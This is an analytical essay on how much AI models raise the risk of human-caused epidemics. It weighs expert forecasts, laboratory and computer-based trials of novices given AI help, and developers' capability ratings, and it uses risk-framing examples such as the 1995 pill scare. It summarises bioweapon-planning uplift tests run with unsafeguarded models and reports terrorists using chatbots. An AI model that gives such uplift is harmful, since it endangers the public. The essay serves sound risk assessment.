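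In this example, the baseline risk without the AI capability is 0.2%, not 0.3%. So the survey's first figure is probably a little higher than a true baseline for 2028, but the difference is small if the experts thought an early pass was very unlikely.

The timing error doesn't show that 1.5% was too low. The experts made that forecast assuming that AI had already matched the virologists, so their views about when that would happen should not have affected it directly. The error could even mean that 1.5% was too high. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists in the 2030s may have imagined a system with many other abilities that AI would have by then, such as guiding a beginner through months of practical work. A model that matched the virologists in 2025 might have had few of those abilities.

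### What the conditional forecasts can't tell us

A conditional forecast describes a world in which the condition is true, and that world is likely to differ in other ways too. If AI matches expert virologists years ahead of schedule, AI is probably progressing fast in general, and the 1.5% includes the effects of that progress. Other tools that could help an attacker may be improving as well, but rapid progress might also alarm governments into acting sooner, which would lower the forecast. The gap of 1.2 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much risk one ability adds, let alone the marginal risk from releasing one model.

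The safeguard forecasts have the same weakness. Governments that made DNA screening compulsory would probably take other biosecurity measures too, and an expert might have included the benefit of those measures in the forecast. To estimate the effect of screening alone, forecasters would have to compare two worlds that differ only in screening.

The follow-up offers a partial check on the 1.5%, because its organisers began planning it in August 2025, after AI had matched the virologists. If its forecasters had agreed with the earlier experts, their median should have been close to 1.5%. It was 0.3%, even though the criteria for the event they were forecasting were slightly easier to meet.

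One possible explanation is that these were different groups of people. Some may not have known about the test result, or may have been relying on safeguards. Matching the virologists may also have seemed less alarming once it had happened and no epidemic had followed. People often overestimate how much a piece of news would change their minds, so the 1.5% is weaker evidence about the risk in 2028 than a forecast from people who had seen what the new models could do.

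### What changed after a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues based their follow-up on a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI-driven biology. The trial compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete three core laboratory tasks.

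| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecaster | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the most about the work. They overestimated how many novices would succeed in each group, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, though, so the comparison between groups of forecasters is uncertain.

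In the first survey, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a difficult test, but in the second they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Raising every forecast because experts are slow to recognise AI progress would have made the second set of predictions worse.

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the trial's results. On the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. This group contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their lower forecasts might deserve extra weight, but only a little, because predicting an epidemic involves questions that predicting a trial of novices doesn't, such as how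 many people want to cause an epidemic.

The forecasts also moved closer together in the second round, which Parry and colleagues describe as greater consensus. But the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results. People tend to move towards a group's view even when they learn nothing new about the subject, so the narrower range doesn't show that the remaining uncertainty is small.

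After the trial, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. On the straight line through their other forecasts, an 11% success rate corresponds to an outbreak risk of about 0.4%. So they expected AI to increase the risk, but by less than fivefold within a few years. Parry and colleagues point out that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks, and the same could happen here.

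### Selection and very small probabilities

People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or work at think tanks that study it, are probably more worried about it than the average biologist, so the survey may overstate how worried biologists are in general. The superforecasters are a useful comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute invited them for their record of forecasting geopolitics, and they gave similar answers. Their forecasts aren't independent of the specialists' views, though, because a generalist forecasting something this technical will probably read what the specialists have written and give it a lot of weight.

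Even a random sample of 46 experts would give an imprecise median. A 95% confidence interval for the whole profession's median would run from the 16th-lowest answer to the 16th-highest. When people disagree as much as the follow-up's forecasters did, the higher of those two answers can be several times the lower.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how well people can forecast probabilities this small. Karger, the survey co-author who also worked on the 2022 tournament, told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Forecasters learn from feedback, and someone who makes hundreds of predictions around 30% can soon check whether about 30% of them came true. But someone who made a hundred predictions of 0.3% would probably never see one come true, whether the right figure was 0.3% or 0.03%.

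Earlier forecasts of terrorism are little help in assessing how well experts judge biological risk. Righetti cites a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No attack causing an epidemic followed, but the question covered so many kinds of weapon that we can learn almost nothing from the outcome.

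The outcome in 2028 also won't show much about whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 consecutive years without a large human-caused epidemic before the evidence would favour 0.3% by ten to one.

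## Has AI already raised the risk by the amounts assumed?

Nobody has shown that AI has already raised the risk by these amounts. The fivefold and sevenfold increases both assume that AI has gained specific abilities, and by late 2026 it had clearly gained only one of them. AI can match expert virologists on a written test, which was the condition for the surveyed experts' 1.5% forecast. Righetti's scenario requires AI to enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a known virus. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices without it. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with newer ones.

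### The virology test

The written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers practical problems in virology, such as working out why an experiment failed. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to identify all the correct ones, which makes the answer hard to guess. Human experts could look up anything but couldn't ask a colleague or an LLM.

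Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. Many people had assumed that this kind of troubleshooting depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. Götting suggested to Transformer that it may only seem tacit because people need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts, while an LLM can connect them without it.

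Models have since done well on more demanding computer-based work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can complete biology tasks that also require software skills, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a demonstration, a model wrote and ran the instructions for a routine procedure on a laboratory robot. The most recent scores have been fairly flat. SecureBio tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct improvement in biology.

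Flat scores could mean that models have stopped getting much better at biology, or that the tests have become too easy to show further progress. Either way, the tests are less informative than they used to be. Righetti points out in an article for the research organisation METR (2026) that when AI did worse than experts, a low score helped to rule out danger. A high score doesn't establish danger, because it measures what the model knows and not what a beginner can do with the answer.

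### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Some of the novices could use several AI models, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. That comparison favors the novices, though, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

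The AI models often scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help, so some novices must have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it.

In a test closer to an attack, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a 2.53-fold gain for Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold gain for the smaller Sonnet 4.

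An attacker's chance of success doesn't rise in proportion to the plan's score. If the score rises from 20% to 50% but the plan still contains one fatal error, the chance of success stays at zero. A small rise in the score could greatly increase that chance if it comes from removing the last fatal error.

A more recent planning trial found much less help from AI. The company Reflection compared its new Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither gives novices material help. But the sample was small and one participant's result was far from the rest, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Comparing two AI models also measures only the marginal risk of one over the other, so it can't show how much either helps compared with the internet.

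### The laboratory trial

The best evidence comes from the trial that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to an AI group (77 people) or an internet-only group (76 people). The AI group used leading models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

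Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three of the tasks that formed the core of the process.

Righetti's scenario requires AI to raise the success rate by ten percentage points, but in the trial the rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, so a true gain of ten points would be hard to reconcile with the result. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 16.6%, we would expect about 13 of the 77 people who had AI to finish. Four did, and we would see four or fewer in only about one trial in 400.

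The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller gain. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The same model directly estimated that AI makes completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely. Multiplying the 1.42 together once for each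 of those tasks would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples the chance.

Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn this head start into a finished product, or might get stuck at the same later step as everyone else.

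The table compares the gains from these studies.

| Task | AI models | Success or score with AI, divided by without |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology problems (Zhang and colleagues) | Mostly early to mid-2025 | 4.16 [2.63 to 6.87] |
| Written attack plan (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 |
| Written attack plan (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 |
| Typical laboratory task, estimated after the trial (Hong and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | 1.42 [0.74 to 2.62] |
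| All three core laboratory tasks, observed (Hong and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | 0.79 [0.24 to 2.62] |

The gain is smaller in laboratory work than in work at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing figures from such different kinds of study, and the rows do measure different things. Still, the fourfold gain at a computer would have been far too high as an estimate of the gain in this laboratory trial.

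### Would newer models do better?

They probably would, but we don't know by how much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, the original trial counted 56 as having requested the right materials. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

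The success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, compared with 20% (12 of 60) overall. If better advice had given everyone a workable plan and they had all succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed this task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, it suggests that bad advice held the novices back, as well as poor practical skills.

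Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but the trial is still needed because beginners would have to get the advice and understand it well enough to use it.

The participants may also not have used the older models as well as they could have. As Righetti notes, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more heavily didn't do better on the easiest core task, and they thought it was less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches it better than reading a description.

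The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a laboratory, supplies and hourly pay, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. These conditions probably made success more common than it would be for an attacker. But AI might help with the parts of an attempt that the trial left out, in which case the trial would understate AI's total effect.

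Righetti suggested in a METR publication that researchers run a trial like this about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which AI companies released several new models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models. Until someone publishes such a trial of 2026 models, claims about their practical effect will rely on computer-based tests and the companies' own judgement.

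### What the developers' ratings mean

In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level and was taking a precautionary approach. By December, according to Transformer, it was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was still only "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High.

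The wording became firmer in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its new models. OpenAI says it has determined that the two models "meet" the High threshold, according to the passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Yet Zvi notes that scores on the tests for High capability had slipped slightly, and SecureBio saw no big jump. OpenAI may have become more confident about a level of ability its models already had, or it may only have changed its phrasing.

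In 2024, Anthropic ran an experiment with basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance. After the planning tests with Claude 4, it added stronger protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats its threshold for help with known weapons as reached, but not its threshold for help with novel ones.

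OpenAI's evidence also suggests that inventing new threats is harder for AI. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, would give useful ideas to someone who lacked specialist knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness" at this. The panel was small, and better questions might have drawn out more useful ideas. But the result is some evidence that Righetti's scenario of AI-assisted virus discovery, which has by far the highest death toll, is still in the future.

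A precautionary rating is a decision about safeguards, not a measurement of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could meaningfully help a novice. Strong safeguards would be sensible, since an unnecessary filter does far less harm than an epidemic. A company that was 95% sure would make the same decision and publish the same rating.

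The ratings also don't include estimates of how many people would attempt an attack or how many people it would kill. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Because a higher rating brings stronger safeguards, a model rated High could add less risk than a weaker model that anybody can download and use without safeguards.

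Último Segundo reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists this year from using its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. We can conclude from these cases that people ask AI for sensitive help, but not how many of them want to hurt anyone, because such research often has peaceful purposes too.

### The dispute between sceptics and believers

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) reviewed the available research and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. It concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. It also argued that a claim of increased risk needs both a sound account of how AI would help an attacker and a rigorous test of that account.

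Brent and McKelvey argued the opposite in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They think AI companies' safety tests rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. People without formal training have carried out difficult technical projects from written instructions, and Brent and McKelvey judged that 2024 models could already accurately describe the work of making a virus.

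The laboratory trial came out after both papers and fully supports neither. It is the kind of rigorous test Peppin and colleagues wanted, and it found no significant effect on the main measure. It also counts against Brent and McKelvey's view, because the trial's models were newer than the ones they had judged and still gave novices a lot of wrong advice. But if wrong advice was a large part of what held the novices back, the sceptics can't assume the barrier will last, since advice can improve much faster than people's manual skills.

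In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet-only group completed the easiest core task, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher, and five people completed all three.

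If beginners can succeed without AI, that is worrying, but it means the baseline risk is higher and AI has less room to multiply their success. Righetti assumes that 1% of graduates could make a known virus without AI, so a gain of ten percentage points would multiply their success rate by 11. Starting from the trial's 6.6%, the same gain would multiply it by only 2.5. The trial's tasks were easier than making a virus from start to finish, so 6.6% is too high for a real attempt. Still, the example shows that evidence of capable novices can lower the estimated relative increase while raising the estimated total risk.

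The two sides also tend to have different attackers in mind. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled people than about novices, and evaluations by Google and Anthropic suggested that AI generally speeds up experts but can confuse beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that AI may improve the abilities of states and other well-resourced groups by a smaller proportion, but that a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms because these groups can already do so much. The trial did not measure AI's effect on any of these people. Righetti wants researchers to start designing trials for experts now, although these trials will be harder to run, partly because expert teams are difficult to recruit.

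The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including for combat operations and designing explosive devices. This fits Olvera's view that most attackers will choose conventional weapons even with AI's help, and it shows that company policies against terrorist use don't keep terrorists from using these tools. In the same article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety anticipates a serious AI incident within a year and names a large biological attack as one possibility. He doesn't give a probability, so we can't compare his warning with the surveys.

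### What multiple the evidence supports

We can put the trial's result into Righetti's model to estimate the change in risk. In the table, only laboratory success changes, and people's willingness to attack stays the same.

| Effect of AI on laboratory success | Relative increase in the yearly probability of an epidemic attack |
|---|---|
| 1.42-fold for everyone except biology PhDs | 1.1-fold |
| 2.62-fold for everyone except biology PhDs | 1.4-fold |
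| 1.42-fold for everyone | 1.4-fold |
| 2-fold for biology PhDs, 1.42-fold for everyone else | 1.9-fold |

The first two rows use the trial's central estimate and the top of its interval. The increase in risk is small in these rows because they assume that AI doesn't help biology PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. The last row uses his assumption that AI doubles the PhDs' success, which nobody has tested in a laboratory.

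The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected lead to a similar estimate by a different method. A straight line through them implies that a 1.42-fold gain from 5% would raise the risk by a little over a tenth.

The evidence best supports a multiple of about 1.1 for novices using mid-2025 models, but it is also consistent with no increase or a multiple near 1.5. These figures are for models without safeguards, so the increase should be smaller for the safeguarded versions that most people use.

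No one has measured how much the models of late 2026 multiply the risk. Better advice and some help for trained biologists could plausibly have doubled it, but that is a judgement based on computer-based tests and Righetti's assumptions. His sevenfold increase would require a roughly tenfold rise in success among people without biology doctorates, as well as a greater willingness to attack. No published trial has found a rise in success that large.

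## What does a fivefold increase mean when the baseline is uncertain?

To work out how much risk AI adds, we need the baseline as well as the multiple:

Absolute increase = baseline × (multiple − 1)

A fivefold increase in risk adds four times the baseline, because we subtract the risk that exists without AI. That is 0.04 percentage points if the baseline yearly probability is 0.01%, and 4 percentage points if it is 1%.

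The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues disagreed even more about the baseline risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The table shows how many percentage points AI would add at each of those baselines and at the median.

| Baseline | Twofold | Fivefold | Sevenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.3% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
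| 1% | 1 | 4 | 6 |

For increases between twofold and sevenfold, the disagreement about the baseline matters far more than the disagreement about how much AI multiplies the risk. Going from a twofold to a sevenfold increase makes the added risk six times larger, while going from the lowest baseline to the highest makes it 200 times larger.

When the multiple is close to one, a small difference in it can greatly change the added risk. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggested multiples of roughly 1.1 to 1.4, depending on whom AI helps. A multiple of 1.4 adds four times as much risk as a multiple of 1.1 (0.4 times the baseline instead of 0.1).

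### Choosing a comparison

Righetti estimates that more capable AI would raise expected deaths from lone attackers from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, a 600% increase. Epidemics of all kinds have killed an average of 2.36 million people a year since 1900, adjusted to today's population. Measured against that baseline, the same 12,000 extra deaths are an increase of only about 0.5%.

The 0.5% share is probably too low, because it is calculated by dividing a difference between medians by a mean. With means for both, the share is about 2%, and with Glennerster and colleagues' lower figure for natural epidemics it is about 20%.

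Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that releasing open-weight models that significantly help amateurs would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, or about 4% of the 2.36 million. The proportional increase in bioterrorism deaths depends on the baseline. It would be 51-fold with Righetti's median of 2,000 deaths a year, but less than 14-fold with the mean of about 8,000.

The useful comparison depends on the decision. A health ministry that plans for every kind of epidemic needs to know the share of the total. Someone who studies lone attackers will care more about the sevenfold rise, because it isolates AI's effect on them. A company deciding whether to add safeguards should compare the deaths they would prevent with what they would cost, and neither figure helps much with that.

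The comparison also matters when AI improves in small steps. Suppose the yearly probability of an epidemic attack with more than 100,000 deaths starts at 0.3%, and four successive models each raise it by half. The probability rises to 0.45%, then 0.68%, 1.01% and 1.52%. Together the four releases raise the risk fivefold, even though each developer could truthfully say that its model was only 1.5 times as risky as the one before. A company that looks only at marginal risk could miss the total increase.

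Sometimes a multiple describes something that contributes to the risk rather than the risk itself. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would slightly more than double the risk of an outbreak. Novices are only one source of that risk, and they need more than laboratory skill to cause an outbreak.

### The contraceptive pill scare

In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that the newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. *Knowing Your Chances*, by Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, reports that the warning went to 190,000 doctors, pharmacists and health officials, and to the media. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. There were also about as many extra births,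 and some 800 more conceptions among girls under 16.

About one in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with two in 7,000 on the newer ones. If a million women had switched from the newer pills to the older ones, they would have avoided about 143 clots. Pregnancy and abortion carry a higher risk of clots than the newer pills do, so women who stopped taking the pill to avoid clots and then became pregnant increased their risk.

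The Chief Medical Officer defended the warning in The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, citing three independent studies that had found twice the risk. But a woman who heard only that her risk had doubled couldn't tell whether it had gone from one in 7,000 to two in 7,000 or from one in seven to two in seven. Gigerenzer and colleagues think clearer reporting could have prevented the panic. They point out that we can calculate a relative risk from two absolute risks, but not the reverse.

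Even the absolute figures for the pill vary. *Why Does Framing Influence Judgment?* (Gigerenzer, 2003) gives one and two in 14,000, half as high. The Independent's *Health* gives 15 and 25 in 100,000, an increase of two-thirds instead of a doubling. It also quotes Ann Furedi, a critic of the warning, who said the same research had shown that even the newer pills were safer than people had realised. In her view, the government could equally well have announced this as good news.

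On these figures, the newer pills caused between 7 and 14 extra clots per 100,000 women. A woman choosing a pill didn't need to know the exact number, because the risk was small across the whole range. For bioterrorism, the highest and lowest credible baselines are so far apart that the absolute figures don't establish whether the risk is small.

Doctors respond to the wording too. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which 91% of Danish general practitioners would recommend a drug when told how much it reduced risk in relative terms, but only 63% would recommend it when told the absolute reduction.

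Mixing relative and absolute figures can mislead readers more than using either kind throughout. A leaflet on hormone replacement therapy described its protection against colorectal cancer as "more than 50 percent" and the possible increase in breast cancer as 0.6%, or six cases in 1,000 women. The 50% amounted to fewer than six cases in 1,000, so the therapy caused more cancers than it prevented. In a 2003 study, 60 of 80 women concluded the opposite from the leaflet. An article about AI would make the same mistake if it described the danger as a fivefold increase and the benefit of a safeguard as less than one percentage point.

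### When a small absolute increase is a warning

An absolute figure can also mislead, especially if the risk is small but growing fast. In this invented example, one yearly risk grows by a tenth every year and another grows fivefold.

| Year | Slowly growing risk | Fast-growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 6.25% |

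In the first year, the slow-growing risk rises by 0.1 percentage points and the fast-growing one by only 0.04. An official who looked only at the absolute increases would give priority to the slow-growing risk. Three years later, the fast-growing risk is more than four times as large as the other. If a defence takes three years to build, the official should have started building it when the fast-growing risk was still tiny.

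A multiple is a growth rate only if its cause keeps recurring. Righetti and the surveyed experts each estimated the effect of AI reaching a particular ability level, not how much risk grows each year. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected novices' laboratory success with AI to grow only slowly. A probability also can't keep growing fivefold, since two more years of such growth in the example would push it past 100%.

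A small absolute increase is a reason to ask what caused it and whether the cause will continue. If a single new model caused it and better models are expected, the increase deserves more attention than its size suggests.

### Adding up the years

A yearly probability also looks small because a year is short. If the yearly probability p stays constant, the chance of at least one epidemic in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the experts' two forecasts, this gives:

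| Yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 53% |

Ten years at the higher rate are as dangerous as 50 years at the lower one. At a constant rate, a 0.3% annual risk is the same as a 14% risk over a working life, but someone who would ignore the first figure might take the second seriously.

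The chance of at least one epidemic rises by a smaller multiple over longer periods. Over 50 years, it rises less than fourfold, from 14% to 53%, because epidemics after the first don't add to it. The expected number of epidemics still rises fivefold, from 0.15 to 0.75, and is the better measure for estimating deaths because it includes every epidemic.

The rates almost certainly won't stay constant, though. The experts gave these forecasts for 2028 only, and AI will keep changing after that. Governments and companies may also respond. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, safeguards cut one of the median expert's forecasts from 1.25% to 0.4%. Ten years at 1.25% a year would mean a 12% chance of an epidemic. If safeguards cut the rate to 0.4% after two years, that chance would be less than 6%. A large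 attack would probably bring in strong measures quickly, so the risk of a second attack may differ from the risk of the first.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic as shifting when a more dangerous period, a "time of perils", begins. It infers the yearly rates from the 2022 tournament's forecasts. The superforecasters' answers imply a baseline of 0.04% and a long-run rate of 0.05%, while the experts' answers imply 0.18% and 0.13%. The two groups disagree more than fourfold about the baseline, and they also disagree about whether the long-run rate is above or below it. A fivefold increase would add 0.16 percentage points to the superforecasters' baseline and 0.72 to the experts'.

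The toll of natural epidemics has also changed over time. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* fits a trend to the share of humanity that epidemics killed each year from 1500 to 2023. The trend falls by about 1% a year, halving about every 65 years, though individual years vary widely around it. If the decline continues, a constant number of deaths from AI-assisted attacks will be a growing share of all epidemic deaths.

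### When the baseline and the multiple are linked

People who think the baseline is high often also think AI will multiply it more. If we find two views that differ in this way equally credible, our average estimate of the risk with AI should be higher than the average baseline times the average multiplier.

| View | Yearly probability without AI | Multiple | Yearly probability with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
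| Sceptical | 0.01% | 2 | 0.02% |
| Worried | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| Average | 0.505% | 3.5 | 2.51% |

The average risk rises almost fivefold, from 0.505% to 2.51%, even though the average multiple is 3.5. Multiplying the average baseline by the average multiple would give 1.77%, which is too low because the worried view has the higher baseline, so its larger multiple applies to nearly all of the risk.

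If we swap the multiples, so that the sceptic expects a fivefold increase and the worried person a twofold one, the average baseline and the average multiple stay the same. But the average risk with AI becomes 1.03%, which is only about a twofold increase.

People who give a high baseline could plausibly give either a high or a low multiple. A generally pessimistic person may choose high numbers for both. But someone who thinks many people can already carry out an attack has a reason to expect a high baseline and a low multiple, because AI can add less.

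Righetti's model can produce the second pattern. Depending on who is willing to attack, it can give a baseline risk of 0.05%, which AI multiplies by 17, or 0.12%, which AI only about doubles. If we give these two versions equal weight, the average risk rises about sevenfold, while the average of the two multiples is nearly ten.

In the table, the worried view accounts for more than 99% of the average risk with AI. This remains largely true even if we find that view much less credible. If it has a 10% chance of being right, the average risk still rises nearly fivefold, from 0.11% to 0.52%, but the absolute increase falls from 2 percentage points to 0.4. So arguing over the multiple may be much less useful than arguing over how likely the worried view is to be right.

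A fair objection is that this lets anyone control the result by proposing an alarming enough view. We should therefore ask what evidence supports such a view before giving it 50%, or even 10%. But ignoring it because most people hold the other view would also be a mistake, and relying on the median forecast comes close to doing that.

The link also affects risk over many years. The chance of an epidemic within 50 years is 92% on the worried view and 1% on the sceptical view, or 47% if we give each view equal weight. Treating the average of 2.51% as a constant yearly rate would give 72%, which is too high because each year without an epidemic is evidence against the worried view. After ten such years, the probability of that view would fall from 50% to 38%. Similarly, the 53% chance over 50 years is too high if the 1.5% yearly rate is an average of very different possible rates.

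### Why the multiple doesn't carry over to extinction

The risk that an epidemic kills everyone is the probability of an epidemic multiplied by the fraction of epidemics that nobody survives. If AI makes epidemics five times as likely, the risk of extinction also rises fivefold only if that fraction stays the same.

Suppose known viruses have a 0.3% chance a year of causing a large epidemic, but can't kill everyone. Suppose also that a new pathogen, worse than any natural one, has a 0.001% chance a year of causing a large epidemic, and that one in ten of those epidemics would end in extinction. The baseline risk of extinction is then one in a million a year. If AI makes only epidemics of known viruses five times as likely, that risk doesn't change. If it instead makes only epidemics of the new pathogen five times as likely, the risk of extinction rises fivefold, but the total probability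 of a large epidemic rises from 0.301% to 0.305%, a change too small for any survey of epidemic risk to detect.

If AI multiplies one part of a risk and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole risk is multiplied by 1 + share × (multiple − 1), where "share" is that part's fraction of the baseline and "multiple" is the factor by which that part grows. If lone attackers made up half of the baseline, a sevenfold rise in their part would raise the total fourfold. If they made up 1% of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, the same sevenfold rise would increase that risk by 6%.

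Expected deaths can rise by a different multiple than the probability of an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario where AI also helps discover viruses, the yearly probability of an epidemic attack with more than 10,000 deaths rises about ninefold, while expected deaths rise 26-fold.

A proportional increase that applies only to smaller epidemics can also have little effect on the total death toll. According to *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, 94% of epidemic deaths since 1500 came from years in which epidemics killed at least 0.1% of humanity, equivalent to about 8 million people today. More than two-thirds of years were milder, and together they account for 6% of the deaths. If deaths in those milder years had been five times as high, the average toll would have risen by only about a quarter.

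The surveyed experts' fivefold increase was in the risk of epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, not the risk of extinction. If we applied it to the tournament forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 would rise from 1% to 5% for the tournament's experts and from 0.01% to 0.05% for its superforecasters. We have no reason to think either group would accept those numbers, especially for AI that only helps people make known viruses.

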